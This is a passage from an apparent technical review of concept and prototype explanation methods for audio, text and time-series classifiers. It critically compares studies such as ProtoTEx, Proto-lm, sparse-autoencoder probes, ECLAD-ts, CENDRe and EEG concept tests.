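Das and Hitzler tried to describe what single neurons respond to. They trained one small network to recognise five music genres and another to recognise five instruments. The networks received 57 measurements of each three-second clip, such as its loudness and tempo, instead of a spectrogram. The researchers then turned some of the measurements into tags, such as "loud" for clips in the loudest quarter of the training data and "soft" for those in the quietest quarter.

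For each of the 32 neurons in a network's last hidden layer, a program searched for a combination of tags that fitted the clips with high activations and excluded those with low ones. The program described one neuron as "noisy and soft" and another as "bright and not rich". Das and Hitzler then tested each description on new clips and kept it if at least half of the matching clips strongly activated the neuron and other clips activated it less in a statistical test.

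Seven of the 32 neurons passed in the genre network and nine in the instrument network. Even these numbers may be too high, because the percentages for each neuron come from only ten clips. Das and Hitzler also tested nine neurons in the genre network and ten in the instrument network without adjusting for the number of tests. With a Bonferroni correction, only four would remain in the genre network and three in the instrument network.

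The tags also came from the same measurements that the networks received as input, an advantage they wouldn't have in most audio models. Neurons in a network that learns from raw sound are likely to be harder to describe. The test doesn't show whether a neuron influences the prediction. Researchers could test that by switching the neuron off and seeing whether the predicted genre changes.

### Audio-language models as concept scorers

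CLAP, an audio-language model, could in principle replace CLIP in a label-free bottleneck. It could then score every clip in an archive of bird recordings for "rising trill" without anyone labeling trills. Its scores would need the same checks as CLIP's, and the audio studies give some reasons for caution.

Sienkiewicz and colleagues used CLAP to check whether their synthetic clips matched their descriptions. On average, the clips matched better than those in another machine-captioned music collection. Many of the human-written MusicCaps descriptions matched their clips very well, but many others hardly matched at all. The researchers think the poor matches come from vague or abstract descriptions, though they also cite research showing that CLAP's agreement with human judgement varies. CLAP may also fail to recognise what an expert heard, and only a person listening to the clips could tell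 which explanation is right.

A good match between a clip and a whole description doesn't confirm each attribute in the description. A clip could match "a slow folk song with acoustic guitar and soft female vocals" quite well without containing a voice. A bottleneck needs a separate score for each concept, so any check of CLAP against people's labels should include clips that lack the concept but belong to the genre where it usually appears.

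Machine-written names can also be too general. Aparin and colleagues collected the sounds that most activated a feature, asked an audio-captioning model to describe them, and had a language model combine the captions. This method identified features for birdsong and ringing alarms, among others, but it named a feature that responded to the syllable "ba" "a man is speaking". The captioning model had been trained mainly on music and environmental sounds, so its captions left out the syllable. The name is true of the recordings but wouldn't help anyone predict when the feature activates.

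### What a listening test would involve

Foscarin and colleagues did the most to make their concepts understandable to listeners. For each concept, they provided five excerpts in which it was strongest and five in which it was weakest, each with playable audio and a piano roll with the relevant notes highlighted. They left a formal test with musicologists to future work, including whether musicologists would agree on names for the concepts. Das and Hitzler also say that experts still need to evaluate their descriptions.

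Ghorbani and colleagues test image concepts by asking people to find the odd one out among six fragments. The same test could work for sound, but six 20-second excerpts take two minutes to hear, so each participant would complete far fewer trials than with pictures. Shorter clips would save time but might cut off a rhythm or melody. Listeners would also need to hear the surrounding sounds at least once, because a patch that seems meaningless alone may be a recognisable part of a call.

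Aparin and colleagues found that some features of the speech models correlated with electrical activity in the brains of 19 people listening to audiobooks, and many of these features responded to particular vowels. This suggests that the models and the brain react to some of the same sounds. It doesn't show that people understand what the features represent, because a person's brain can respond to a vowel without that understanding. A better test would play people examples of a feature and ask them to predict which new recordings activate it.

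## Concepts and prototypes in text models

Some of the difficulties with audio don't arise with text. A reader can understand an example sentence in a few seconds, and many concepts already have everyday names, such as "polite" or "complains about the service". Language models can also suggest concepts for a collection of texts and label the texts cheaply. Connecting these names and examples to what a model computes is harder.

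### What is different about text

The meaning of a word depends on the words around it. "Cheap" is usually praise for a train ticket but criticism of a film's special effects. Language models therefore represent each word with a vector, called an embedding, that also reflects the rest of the text. In *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021) point out that an explanation can't easily show this context. An explanation may highlight four words when the model also relied on others.

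A concept can also span a whole passage. A review can be sarcastic without containing any sarcastic phrase, so an analyst must decide whether to use the embedding of one word, usually the last, or to combine the embeddings of all the words.

No one can read a sentence directly off an embedding. Embeddings vary continuously, but text consists of separate words, so most points between the embeddings of two sentences don't correspond to any sentence. In ProtoPNet, by contrast, each cell of the grid corresponds to a region of the photograph, so software can draw a box around it. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) say in *Proto-lm* that techniques for displaying image prototypes don't carry over to language, so researchers show a nearby training text instead.

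### Sentences, word groups and spans as prototypes

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *PROTOTEX*, built a prototype network that detects propaganda in news sentences. It compares the embedding $x_i$ of a whole sentence with 20 prototypes $p_j$, and a linear layer turns the distances into a prediction. Two training terms tie the $m$ prototypes to the $n$ training sentences:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i \lVert p_j - x_i \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j \lVert x_i - p_j \rVert^2$$

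$\mathcal{L}_1$ brings every prototype close to at least one sentence, and $\mathcal{L}_2$ brings every sentence close to at least one prototype. Neither stops several prototypes from ending up near the same sentence. When Das and colleagues listed the five sentences nearest to each prototype, the 100 entries included only 17 different sentences. Rescaling the distances during training raised that number to 88.

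In propaganda detection, ordinary sentences have little in common except that they lack propaganda, so it is unclear what a typical one looks like. Das and colleagues gave the non-propaganda class a single prototype and trained it separately from the other 19. A reader who asks why a sentence is not propaganda still gets only a few unrelated sentences that also lack it.

Friedrich and colleagues' model, Proto-Trex, has one version that compares whole texts and another that compares groups of four words. A text of 40 words contains 91,390 possible groups of four, too many to check one by one. The second version therefore uses either a sliding window or an attention layer meant to select the most important words first. The attention layer tended to select punctuation and very common words, and it was less accurate than the window.

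Proto-lm also compares whole texts, but it gives some words more weight than others and can highlight those words for the reader. It uses far more prototypes, and its accuracy rose until it had about 1,000 of them.

*Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) introduces ProtoLens, which selects a separate span of text for each prototype. It cuts a review into overlapping windows, typically of five words, and measures how similar each one is to the prototype. A small network uses these similarities to set the centre and width of the span. In a review of a crime comedy, for example, three prototypes matched phrases about entertainment, humour and acting.

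| Model | What it compares with a prototype | What the reader sees | Link between prototype and displayed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTEx | A whole sentence | The nearest training sentences | Nearest match only |
| Proto-Trex, whole texts | A whole text | The nearest training text | The prototype moves onto the text |
| Proto-Trex, word groups | Four words | The nearest training words | Nearest match only |
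| Proto-lm | A whole text, with weighted words | The nearest training text of the same class | Nearest match only |
| ProtoLens | A span | Three training sentences | Training pulls the prototype towards their average |

Das and colleagues call their explanations faithful by design because the distances to the prototypes fully determine the prediction. This is true of the distances, but the reader sees a sentence that lies near a prototype, and that sentence may lack whatever the prototype responds to.

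Proto-Trex avoids this gap for whole texts by moving each prototype onto a training text, as ProtoPNet does with patches. The table shows how this affects accuracy (averaged over classes) with two text encoders, the pretrained networks that compute the embeddings.

| Encoder | Yelp reviews, before and after | Film reviews, before and after | Toxic comments, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
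| SBERT | 94.1% → 93.6% | 83.2% → 80.1% | 83.1% → 73.2% |
| CLIP's text encoder | 93.4% → 87.2% | 73.6% → 63.5% | 80.7% → 67.8% |

These drops measure how poorly the nearest text substitutes for the original prototype. The model lost accuracy even on Yelp, where Friedrich and colleagues started from 200,000 reviews, so a shortage of texts isn't the only cause. For word groups, they found that the embeddings depended too much on context for projection to work, so they did not project those prototypes.

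Spans are easier to read than whole texts, but they bring back the problem of context. In one of Wei and Zhu's examples, a negative film review contained the words "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours". ProtoLens matched them to a prototype represented by sentences about forcing oneself to sit through a film or giving up halfway. The topic is similar, but the phrase isn't a complaint and could describe a film the writer enjoyed. The match still pushed the model towards a negative prediction, which was correct for the review as a whole.

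### Accuracy compared with ordinary classifiers

ProtoTEx and an ordinary classifier built on the same encoder, BART, both had an average F1 score of 0.75, while a method that looks up the nearest training sentences scored 0.67. Proto-Trex's results were more uneven. With word groups and GPT-2 as the encoder, it was 95.3% accurate on Yelp, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary classifier. With whole texts and SBERT, it was 73.2% accurate on toxic comments, compared with 84.4% for an ordinary classifier.

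Wei and Zhu also included a much simpler "bag of words" model, which applies logistic regression to the word counts in a review and ignores word order. Anyone can read its weights directly. The table compares its accuracy with that of ProtoLens, two older prototype networks and a classifier based on MPNet, a pretrained language model.

| Model | Films (IMDB) | Amazon | Yelp | Hotels | Games (Steam) |
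|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bag of words | 87.7% | 83.0% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 84.4% |
| ProSeNet | 86.3% | 87.5% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 83.4% |
| ProtoryNet | 87.1% | 89.0% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| MPNet | 84.6% | 89.9% | 95.0% | 96.1% | 91.3% |
| ProtoLens | 90.3% | 93.7% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 93.1% |

On film reviews, a word-count classifier beat MPNet as well as the two older prototype networks, which suggests that the MPNet classifier was a weak baseline there. On the hotel collection, the smallest with 4,508 reviews, ProtoLens beat MPNet by only 0.2 percentage points.

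Xie and colleagues applied proto-lm to BIOSSES, a collection of only 100 pairs of biomedical sentences that experts rated for similarity from 0 to 4. Prototypes made the predictions worse with each of two encoders, raising the mean squared error from 1.14 to 1.32 with one and from 1.08 to 1.16 with the other. Xie and colleagues nonetheless describe these results as competitive. On 1,852 abstracts about cancer, prototypes slightly improved the F1 score with one encoder and lowered it by more than two points with the other. Results from such small collections are imprecise, but these give no sign that prototypes help when texts are scarce.

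### Removing the prototypes

One way to test whether a model relies on its prototypes is to remove those that mattered most for a prediction. Xie and colleagues set the weights of the most similar prototypes to zero and measured the relative drop in the model's output for its original prediction:

$$\text{Comp} = \frac{s(P) - s(P \setminus P_k)}{s(P)}$$

Here $s(P)$ is the output with all prototypes, and $P_k$ contains the top $k$ per cent of them. The drop generally grew as $k$ rose from 1 to 50, while removing the least similar prototypes had little effect.

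When Friedrich and colleagues removed only the top prototype for each film review, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 69.7% in the model that uses SBERT to compare whole texts. In the model that uses GPT-2 to compare word groups, it fell from 84.6% to 49.9%, about what guessing would give.

These tests confirm that the prototypes affect the prediction, as they must in models that classify a text by its similarity to them, but they don't test the displayed text. The word-group model depended most on its top prototype, yet it is also the version whose prototypes aren't projected onto the words a reader sees. Projection tests the displayed text more directly because it makes the model use that text's embedding.

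Proto-lm also had a slight conflict between accuracy and the variety of its prototypes. Xie and colleagues varied how many prototypes each training text pulls towards itself. The share of prototypes with a unique nearest text was highest when each text pulled only one. Pulling more made the model slightly more accurate, but many prototypes then had the same nearest text.

### Whether the examples help readers

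Das and colleagues asked online workers to judge whether 20 sentences contained propaganda, and collected 540 responses. A model had misclassified half of the sentences, and the participants knew this. Without help, they were right 59% of the time. Accuracy fell to 44% when they saw five randomly chosen training sentences presented as an explanation, so irrelevant examples can make people's judgments worse.

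To estimate the effect of a better or worse model, Das and colleagues selected responses so that the model was right in 0%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. When participants saw both the examples and the model's prediction, their accuracy was 26% if the model was always wrong, 67% if it was right 75% of the time, and 84% if it was always right. Good predictions helped people do better than they did alone, but people still did worse than the model when it was right 75% or 100% of the time. Participants also expected the model to be wrong half the time, and they might have trusted a better one more.

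In a second task, people guessed the model's prediction from the examples. They were right 50% of the time with the prototypes' examples and 43% with random ones, but they said they couldn't tell in 8% and 23% of cases, respectively. When they did guess, they were right about 54% of the time with the prototypes' examples and 56% with random ones. The prototypes' examples seem to have made people more willing to answer without making their answers more accurate.

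Xie and colleagues obtained much higher figures in a similar test. Three workers judged 50 examples from each of two tasks: classifying sentences from film reviews and deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Questions and answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random examples | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Prototypes from Proto-lm | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| LIME (highlights influential words) | 87.3% | 90.3% |

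For film reviews, the advantage over LIME is about four judgements out of 150. The advantage over random examples is large, but random examples may also have confused these workers. Proto-lm was up to 97% accurate on the film reviews, so someone who ignored the explanation and judged each review correctly would nearly always match the model. A better test would use sentences that the model gets wrong, because workers would then need the explanation to predict the model's output.

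Users can write prototypes for a text model themselves, which is difficult to do with images or sound. In a small archive, an expert could write a clear example of a rare category instead of waiting for one to turn up. Friedrich and colleagues replaced a long, rambling prototype for negative Yelp reviews with the sentence "They offer a bad service," and accuracy went from 93.6% to 93.8%. But every replacement they tried gave almost the same accuracy, so accuracy can't show whether a new prototype is good.

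### A bottleneck that penalises leakage

In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to propose concepts for news articles, such as "athletic performance" and "championships". Other pretrained models then scored how well each concept fitted each article's text and picture.

Their concept bottleneck model (CBM), called f-CBM, works with text alone or with text and images. To reduce leakage, it adds a penalty for each concept during training:

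$$\text{penalty}_i = \left(\frac{m_i - d_i}{h}\right)^2$$

Here $m_i$ is the estimated mutual information between the label and the model's score for concept $i$, $d_i$ is the same quantity for the score in the training data, and $h$ is the uncertainty about the label. The penalty is zero when the model's score is exactly as informative about the label as the training score. In one example of the penalty's effect, the model's scores for "athletic performance" separated articles about food, music and technology early in training, although the concept should barely distinguish them. Later, the three groups had almost the same scores.

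The final layer also gives each concept a curve for each class instead of the usual single weight, so a concept can stop adding to a class's score beyond a certain point. Moreau and colleagues expected this flexibility to reduce leakage too, because a model with a rigid final layer may distort its concept scores to compensate.

The table gives results for AG News, a collection of news texts. CT-CBM is an earlier text bottleneck that selects a subset of the concepts and uses a temporary side channel during training. The leakage score is based on the same fraction as the penalty, but it doesn't square the fraction and counts negative values as zero.

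| Model | Accuracy | Concept error | Leakage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.6% | | |
| CBM, trained independently | 86.6% | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| Label-free CBM | 91.0% | 1.264 | 0.212 |
| CT-CBM | 91.0% | 0.101 | 0.244 |
| f-CBM | 90.6% | 0.056 | 0.005 |

(The label-free model's concept error is not a fair comparison, because its training matches the pattern of the scores and ignores their scale.)

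On DBpedia, another text collection, f-CBM had a leakage score of 0.003 against 0.448 for CT-CBM, with nearly the same accuracy. The penalty therefore works as Moreau and colleagues intended, but it can't detect leakage already in the machine-made training scores.

Moreau and colleagues tested corrections on N24News, where each article comes with a picture. They replaced the models' concept scores with the training scores, one concept at a time. Only f-CBM kept improving. CT-CBM got worse, the label-free model hardly changed, and the independently trained CBM improved at first and then declined. This is good evidence that low leakage makes a bottleneck respond sensibly to corrections. But the corrections came from machine-generated scores rather than from a person, and f-CBM was already 97.7% accurate at sorting articles into four categories, which left little room for improvement.

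The penalty would be harder to use with only a few dozen texts, because the estimates of mutual information would be rough and the model might remove real differences between classes or miss leakage.

Corrections change a number inside the model, but text also allows a more direct test. A writer can change a restaurant review so that the service is bad and everything else stays the same. The difference between the model's outputs for the two versions shows how much the service affects its output, and an explanation method should estimate a similar effect. Writing such pairs takes work, but researchers could use a few hundred to check many explanation methods on the same model.

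### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers thousands of ready-made features for a language model, so someone with little labelled data might only need to choose a few relevant ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including recognising front-page headlines, grammatical sentences and happy tweets. They ran the main experiments on Gemma-2-9B, a language model with published SAEs, and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

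For each text, they took the model's activation at the last token (a word or part of a word) and computed its SAE features. They then ranked the features by the gap between their average values in the two classes:

$$\text{gap}_i = \left|\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-}\right|$$

Here $\bar z_i^{+}$ and $\bar z_i^{-}$ are the average values of feature $i$ over the positive and negative training texts. The SAE probe was a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128 features. The ordinary probes used the activations directly, with five methods ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network.

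Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They measured how well this person would do on the test set with and without SAE probes among the options. They didn't compare the best SAE probe with the best ordinary one on the test set because some SAE would have won by chance.

With up to 1,024 training texts per task, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in three ways:

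- Fewer examples. They used 20 training set sizes between 2 and 1,024 texts.
- Unequal classes. The share of positive texts ranged from 5% to 95%.
- Wrong labels. They flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Because this also corrupts the validation data, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any training set size or class balance, and the SAE probe did no better than logistic regression at any level of label noise. The practitioner chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks in some settings, so they had a fair chance to help. With few examples, one likely reason is that choosing features also requires data, and the SAEs in these tests had between about 16,000 and one million features. Choosing between methods on so few examples is also unreliable and could hide a small advantage, but anyone with a small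 dataset faces the same problem.

SAE probes also performed worse on texts unlike their training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the area fell to 0.64, because the feature represented the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

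Concepts that extend over a passage at first seemed to suit SAEs better. Taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value at the last token, raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still saw only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave them a way to combine all tokens:

$$\left[\text{softmax}_t(X_t \cdot q)\right] \cdot \left[X v\right]$$

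Each row $X_t$ of the matrix $X$ is the activation at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ sets the weight of each token, and $v$ measures the evidence at that token. With this improvement, the share of tasks on which SAE probes did better fell to 8.7%. An earlier report of an advantage for SAEs relied on a single dataset and a weaker way of combining tokens for the ordinary probe.

SAE features have names, unlike ordinary probes, and these names can help researchers find problems in a dataset. One feature responded mainly to full stops, and it separated human-written from machine-written text because the machine-written examples more often ended with one. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at where it responded most. The SAE was more convenient because tools for naming its features already existed.

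The machine-written descriptions were sometimes wrong, too. One feature identified Italian places with an area under the curve of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who relied on that description would have rejected the best feature for the task.

One result was more favourable to SAEs. In a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the predictions of a single SAE feature differed from many of the labels, and a vote among three language models judged 25% of a sample of the labels to be wrong. On the sentences judged to be mislabelled, the feature was much more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels. Its accuracy over all the sentences was about the same as the regression's, so it must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones.

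These results are strong evidence that published SAEs don't make up for a lack of labelled texts, though SAEs may still be useful for other purposes. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried eight SAE designs. The newer ones did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant. If a linear probe can already find a concept easily in the activations, even perfect features might help it only a little.

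### Features for rare concepts

A general SAE may have no feature for the concept a specialist wants to find. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites earlier work on a very large SAE that had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but not for smaller places such as coffee shops. That work suggested that capturing a concept appearing once in a billion tokens might take a billion features.

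Muhamed and colleagues propose training a specialised SAE instead. They start with a few texts on the subject, search a large general collection for similar ones, and continue training an existing SAE on the results. For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens and found 13.9 million tokens of related text. The specialised SAE had features for more of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE trained further in the same way on general text.

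Searching for texts by embedding gave better results than searching by keyword, especially on physics texts in a different format from the original sample. Training the SAE repeatedly on the sample itself helped with similar texts but made it worse on texts in the other format. A small collection is therefore more useful for finding other texts than as the main training data.

They also tried a training objective that pays more attention to badly reconstructed examples. For $N$ examples with losses $L_i$, it is

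$$\tilde L = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, their average is 2, but this formula gives 2.86 when $t = 5$ because it gives more weight to high losses. Rare concepts often have high losses, so the SAE is more likely to learn them. It would also be more likely to learn spelling mistakes and damaged files, which could matter in a small collection.

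Muhamed and colleagues tested whether the specialised features are useful by training a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could rely on gender. They used five biographies to retrieve eight million tokens, specialised the SAEs on those tokens, then removed features linked to gender. They report a 12.5% increase in accuracy for the group on which the classifier did worst.

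This is consistent with the results on probes, because removing an unwanted concept is a different task from detecting one. But the choice of which features to remove, and how many, relied on biographies that included female professors and male nurses. Someone with only the original training data couldn't have made that choice in the same way.

Specialised SAEs also need much more text than the five biographies in that experiment. The general SAEs had already learned from two billion tokens, and the search could find eight million more tokens because biographies are common online. For an archive of letters in a little-used dialect, there may be no larger collection to search.

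## Concepts and prototypes in time-series models

Most people can't read the trace of a vibration sensor or an electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity). Even specialists have names for only some of the patterns in such data.

### Why image methods need changes

A part of a photograph is a region, but a pattern in a time series can be either a shape at one moment, such as a dip after a heartbeat, or a vibration that lasts for the whole recording. Highlighting time steps can't explain such a vibration, because every step would be highlighted.

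Many recordings also have several channels, one per sensor. The colour channels of a photograph all show the same object, whereas the temperature and pressure in a machine can change in quite different ways at the same moment. An explanation therefore has to show which channel matters.

MultiVISION, an early method for extracting concepts from time series, finds highly active units in a network, cuts out the receptive field of each one (the stretch of input that can affect its activation) and clusters the pieces. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2025), in *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts*, point out that this doesn't work in deep networks. With ten blocks, InceptionTime, a network for classifying time series, has a receptive field of 343 steps, but each series in GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, has only 150. MultiVISION can therefore end up clustering whole recordings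 instead of pieces of them.

### Extracting concepts from every time step

ECLAD-ts avoids cutting out pieces. It adapts an image method to convolutional networks for time series, which slide the same filters along the whole signal, and it has four steps:

1. Describe. The method takes the activations of several layers, stretches each layer's output to the length of the series, and joins them into one long list of numbers per time step.
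2. Cluster. K-means sorts the lists from many series into groups, and each group is a concept.
3. Locate. In each series, the method marks the time steps whose lists lie closest to the centre of the concept's group.
4. Score. The method calculates how the network's output would respond to small changes at the marked steps.

For concept $j$ and channel $c$, the score starts from the sum

$$r_{j,c}(x) = \sum_{t \in T_j(x)} \frac{\partial D(x)}{\partial x_{t,c}}$$

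where $T_j(x)$ contains the marked steps, $x_{t,c}$ is the reading of channel $c$ at time $t$, and $D(x)$ measures how far apart the network's class scores are. ECLAD-ts averages this over the series that contain the concept and rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1.

Holzapfel and colleagues take a negative score to mean that a concept makes the network less confident in its prediction. But the formula measures the effect of raising the signal, which doesn't always strengthen the concept. If a network relies on a dip, raising the signal makes the dip shallower, so the network's main evidence could get a negative score. If a concept includes both a rise and a fall, the two effects may cancel out. The same team says that the sign of a later score, based on similar gradients, has no meaning on its own.

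### Planted patterns

Nobody knows in advance which patterns a trained network uses, so Holzapfel and colleagues generated series with patterns in known places. In the first dataset, half of the series contain a shape on a noisy background and the others contain only the background. The second dataset has an upward bump in one class and a downward bump in the other. The third has two channels and three classes: a pattern in the first channel, a different pattern in the second, or neither. The researchers trained InceptionTime, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 networks on each dataset, with ten random seeds for each architecture. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on validation data.

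On the first dataset, ECLAD-ts found separate concepts for the shape and the background, and it rated the background as more important. The networks seemed to rely on whether the background was unbroken rather than on the shape, which Holzapfel and colleagues call a shortcut. Both rules give the right answer on these data, but if a loose cable interrupted the signal, a network relying on the background might detect the shape when it isn't there.

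The other methods did much worse than ECLAD-ts. MultiVISION found only background on the first dataset. ConceptSHAP, an image method, matched the planted patterns only in InceptionTime, and partly by luck, because its concepts often covered entire series of one class. On the dataset with bumps, neither method matched a planted pattern in any run. ECLAD-ts was the only method to match patterns on the two-channel data, but that test favours it because the others don't separate channels.

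ConceptSHAP also had trouble scoring the importance of concepts. It removes one concept at a time and measures how much accuracy a small retrained model loses. When two concepts carry the same information, removing only one doesn't reduce accuracy, so both look unimportant.

ECLAD-ts also gave sensible results on real data. In the GunPoint dataset, actors either draw a replica gun or point with an empty hand. Earlier research had found that the gun adds a lifting movement, while an empty hand overshoots slightly on the way down. ECLAD-ts found concepts at both of these points in the movement. In data from a metal press, it showed that the network had mistaken a slope in one production run for a slope typical of the other class. An engineer would know from this which part of the signal to inspect.

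Holzapfel and colleagues used at least 2,560 series to extract the concepts from each network. They tried between 3 and 20 concepts and chose by eye which results to show. With a few dozen recordings, it would be harder to tell whether an extra concept is a real pattern or an accident of the clustering.

### Concepts as frequencies

A later method by the same team, *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026), chooses the number of concepts automatically and can display them as frequencies. It first sorts the activations into 50 small groups, then merges similar groups into concepts. It tries every number of concepts from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the highest silhouette score, which is high when each small group is much closer to the others in its own concept than to those in the nearest other concept.

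CENDRe also changes how concepts are located. ECLAD-ts marks the time step where a pattern appears in the activations, but in a deep layer the cause may lie more than a hundred steps away. CENDRe instead calculates which changes to the input would make the concept more strongly present. For frequencies, it rewrites the series as a sum of waves (a Fourier transform) and calculates

$$m(f) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial \log P_f}\right)$$

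Here $\rho$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and $P_f$ is the signal's power at frequency $f$. A high value means a stronger wave at that frequency would strengthen the concept.

Holzapfel and colleagues tested this on series whose classes differed only in their frequency bands, for example 70–75 Hz in one class and 170–175 Hz in the other. They saw no pattern when they marked the concepts in time, but when they marked them by frequency, the concepts in their examples were concentrated in a few bands that included the planted ones.

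CENDRe was then applied to networks that detect damaged bearings from vibrations. In the first dataset, which has one sensor at each end of a motor, the main concept was a sharp peak near 2 kHz at the drive end. In the second, the concepts from InceptionTime and DenseNet fell in the same four frequency ranges, at about 0.6–1.3, 2, 3.4 and 10 kHz. Engineers commonly inspect this region for faults, so an expert could judge whether the networks rely on plausible evidence.

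The agreement between the two networks is encouraging, but both results may partly reflect where the vibrations are strongest. The formula measures the effect of a percentage change in power, so a band with little energy can hardly appear important. Filtering out one band and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test.

Concepts are sometimes easier to read over time than by frequency. In a dataset from chip manufacturing, one concept was spread almost evenly over all frequencies because it came from sudden steps in the signal, which contain waves of many frequencies. It was much clearer when shown over time.

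### How much planted patterns can prove

To compare the methods, Holzapfel and colleagues planted squares, triangles and circles in series of 400 steps. They trained three kinds of network 11 times on each of nine datasets. Every method used 256 series to extract concepts. The overlap score measures how well the best concept for each planted pattern stays inside it. The importance score is

$$\frac{\sum_k A_k I_k}{\sum_k I_k}$$

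where $I_k$ is the importance of concept $k$ and $A_k$ is the share of the concept that lies inside the planted pattern it fits best.

| Method | Overlap | Importance |
|---|---:|---:|
| ECLAD-ts | 0.741 | 0.556 |
| CENDRe, number of concepts set by hand | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| CENDRe, automatic (silhouette) | 0.651 | 0.792 |
| CENDRe, automatic (density-based clustering) | 0.633 | 0.858 |
| MultiVISION | 0.525 | 0.722 |

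ECLAD-ts had an advantage on overlap because Holzapfel and colleagues reported its results at the number of concepts that gave the best overlap. They suggest that CENDRe may also have scored lower because the network recognises a square by its corners, in which case CENDRe is right to highlight only part of the square. This is plausible, but the planted pattern shows where the square is but not which part of it the network uses. Smoothing the corners of some squares and checking whether the prediction changes would help settle the question.

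A more serious weakness is that the importance score can reward a meaningless concept. Holzapfel and colleagues count the regions without a shape as a planted pattern, because a network can also learn the absence of a shape. A shape takes up 40 of the 400 steps, so a meaningless concept spread evenly over the series would have at least 90% of its weight in a region that counts as a pattern. A method that returned only this concept would score at least 0.9 for importance, more than any method in the table. This may be why MultiVISION scored higher than ECLAD-ts on importance even though MultiVISION's concepts showed no coherent pattern.

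By the same reasoning, the evenly spread concept would get an overlap of about 0.5, close to MultiVISION's 0.525. The automatic version of CENDRe had an average overlap of 0.51 in the frequency tests, so the individual examples are better evidence for its frequency concepts than that average.

A network can also solve the task in a way its designers didn't intend. Holzapfel and colleagues planted frequencies only in single-channel series because they expected a network given two channels to learn local shapes instead. The planted patterns are therefore a reasonable guide to what a network has learned only when the data leave it few other ways to solve the task.

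Results also varied a lot between runs, so an analyst with a single trained network can't know whether its concepts are typical. In a test of the automatic method on four datasets, the random seed explained about 70% of the variation in overlap, while the number of small groups explained 2%.

The 256 series are a tenth of the number in the ECLAD-ts study, but neither study varied the number of series, so they don't show how few would be enough. Each series supplies many time steps to cluster, but neighbouring steps have similar activations and aren't independent examples.

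### Named concepts in brain recordings

Extraction leaves people to work out what each pattern means. For EEG, doctors already have names for many patterns, and two teams used them with TCAV. Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, studied BENDR, a network pretrained on unlabelled EEG recordings. (The version they tested leaves out BENDR's transformer layers, despite the title.) Brenner, Knispel and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, trained a network to tell abnormal recordings from normal ones. They found several ways to obtain concept examples:

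| Source of examples | Example of a concept | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Events marked by experts | Epileptic discharges, eye movements | Both |
| Estimated activity in a brain area and frequency band | Alpha waves in the right motor cortex | Madsen and colleagues |
| Recordings filtered to one frequency band | Theta waves | Brenner and colleagues |
| Simulated waves | Theta waves | Brenner and colleagues |
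| Patient records | Age, sex | Brenner and colleagues |

Only the marked events require an expert to label each example, but the brain-area concepts still needed a lot of data. Madsen and colleagues started with 69,652 recordings and ended up with 200 that they had checked by hand, about 70 hours in total. They then used the scalp readings to estimate activity in each of 23 areas on each side of the brain.

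### What the EEG concepts revealed

Madsen and colleagues used at most 40 examples per concept. In a network that detects seizures, two kinds of repeated epileptic discharge had high TCAV scores in nearly all the layers they tested. In a network that tells left fist movements from right ones, activity in the right motor cortex counted towards "left" in all five layers, which makes sense because the right side of the brain controls the left hand. Activity in the primary visual cortex, used as a comparison, had no significant effect.

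The concept name "alpha activity in the right motor cortex" is slightly misleading, though. Madsen and colleagues assigned each four-second window to the area whose activity differed most from its usual level, in either direction. Alpha waves normally weaken in an active area, so the concept's examples can include windows with unusually little alpha activity.

Brenner and colleagues criticise the event concepts in the earlier study by Madsen and colleagues, who cut 60-second windows around the events to match the input of their seizure detector. Many events are much shorter, so a window may contain several kinds of event. Brenner and colleagues instead cut out only the event itself. But their contrast examples were a minute long, so a CAV could partly represent clip length. They reduced this risk by also comparing the event concepts with each other, which gave similar results.

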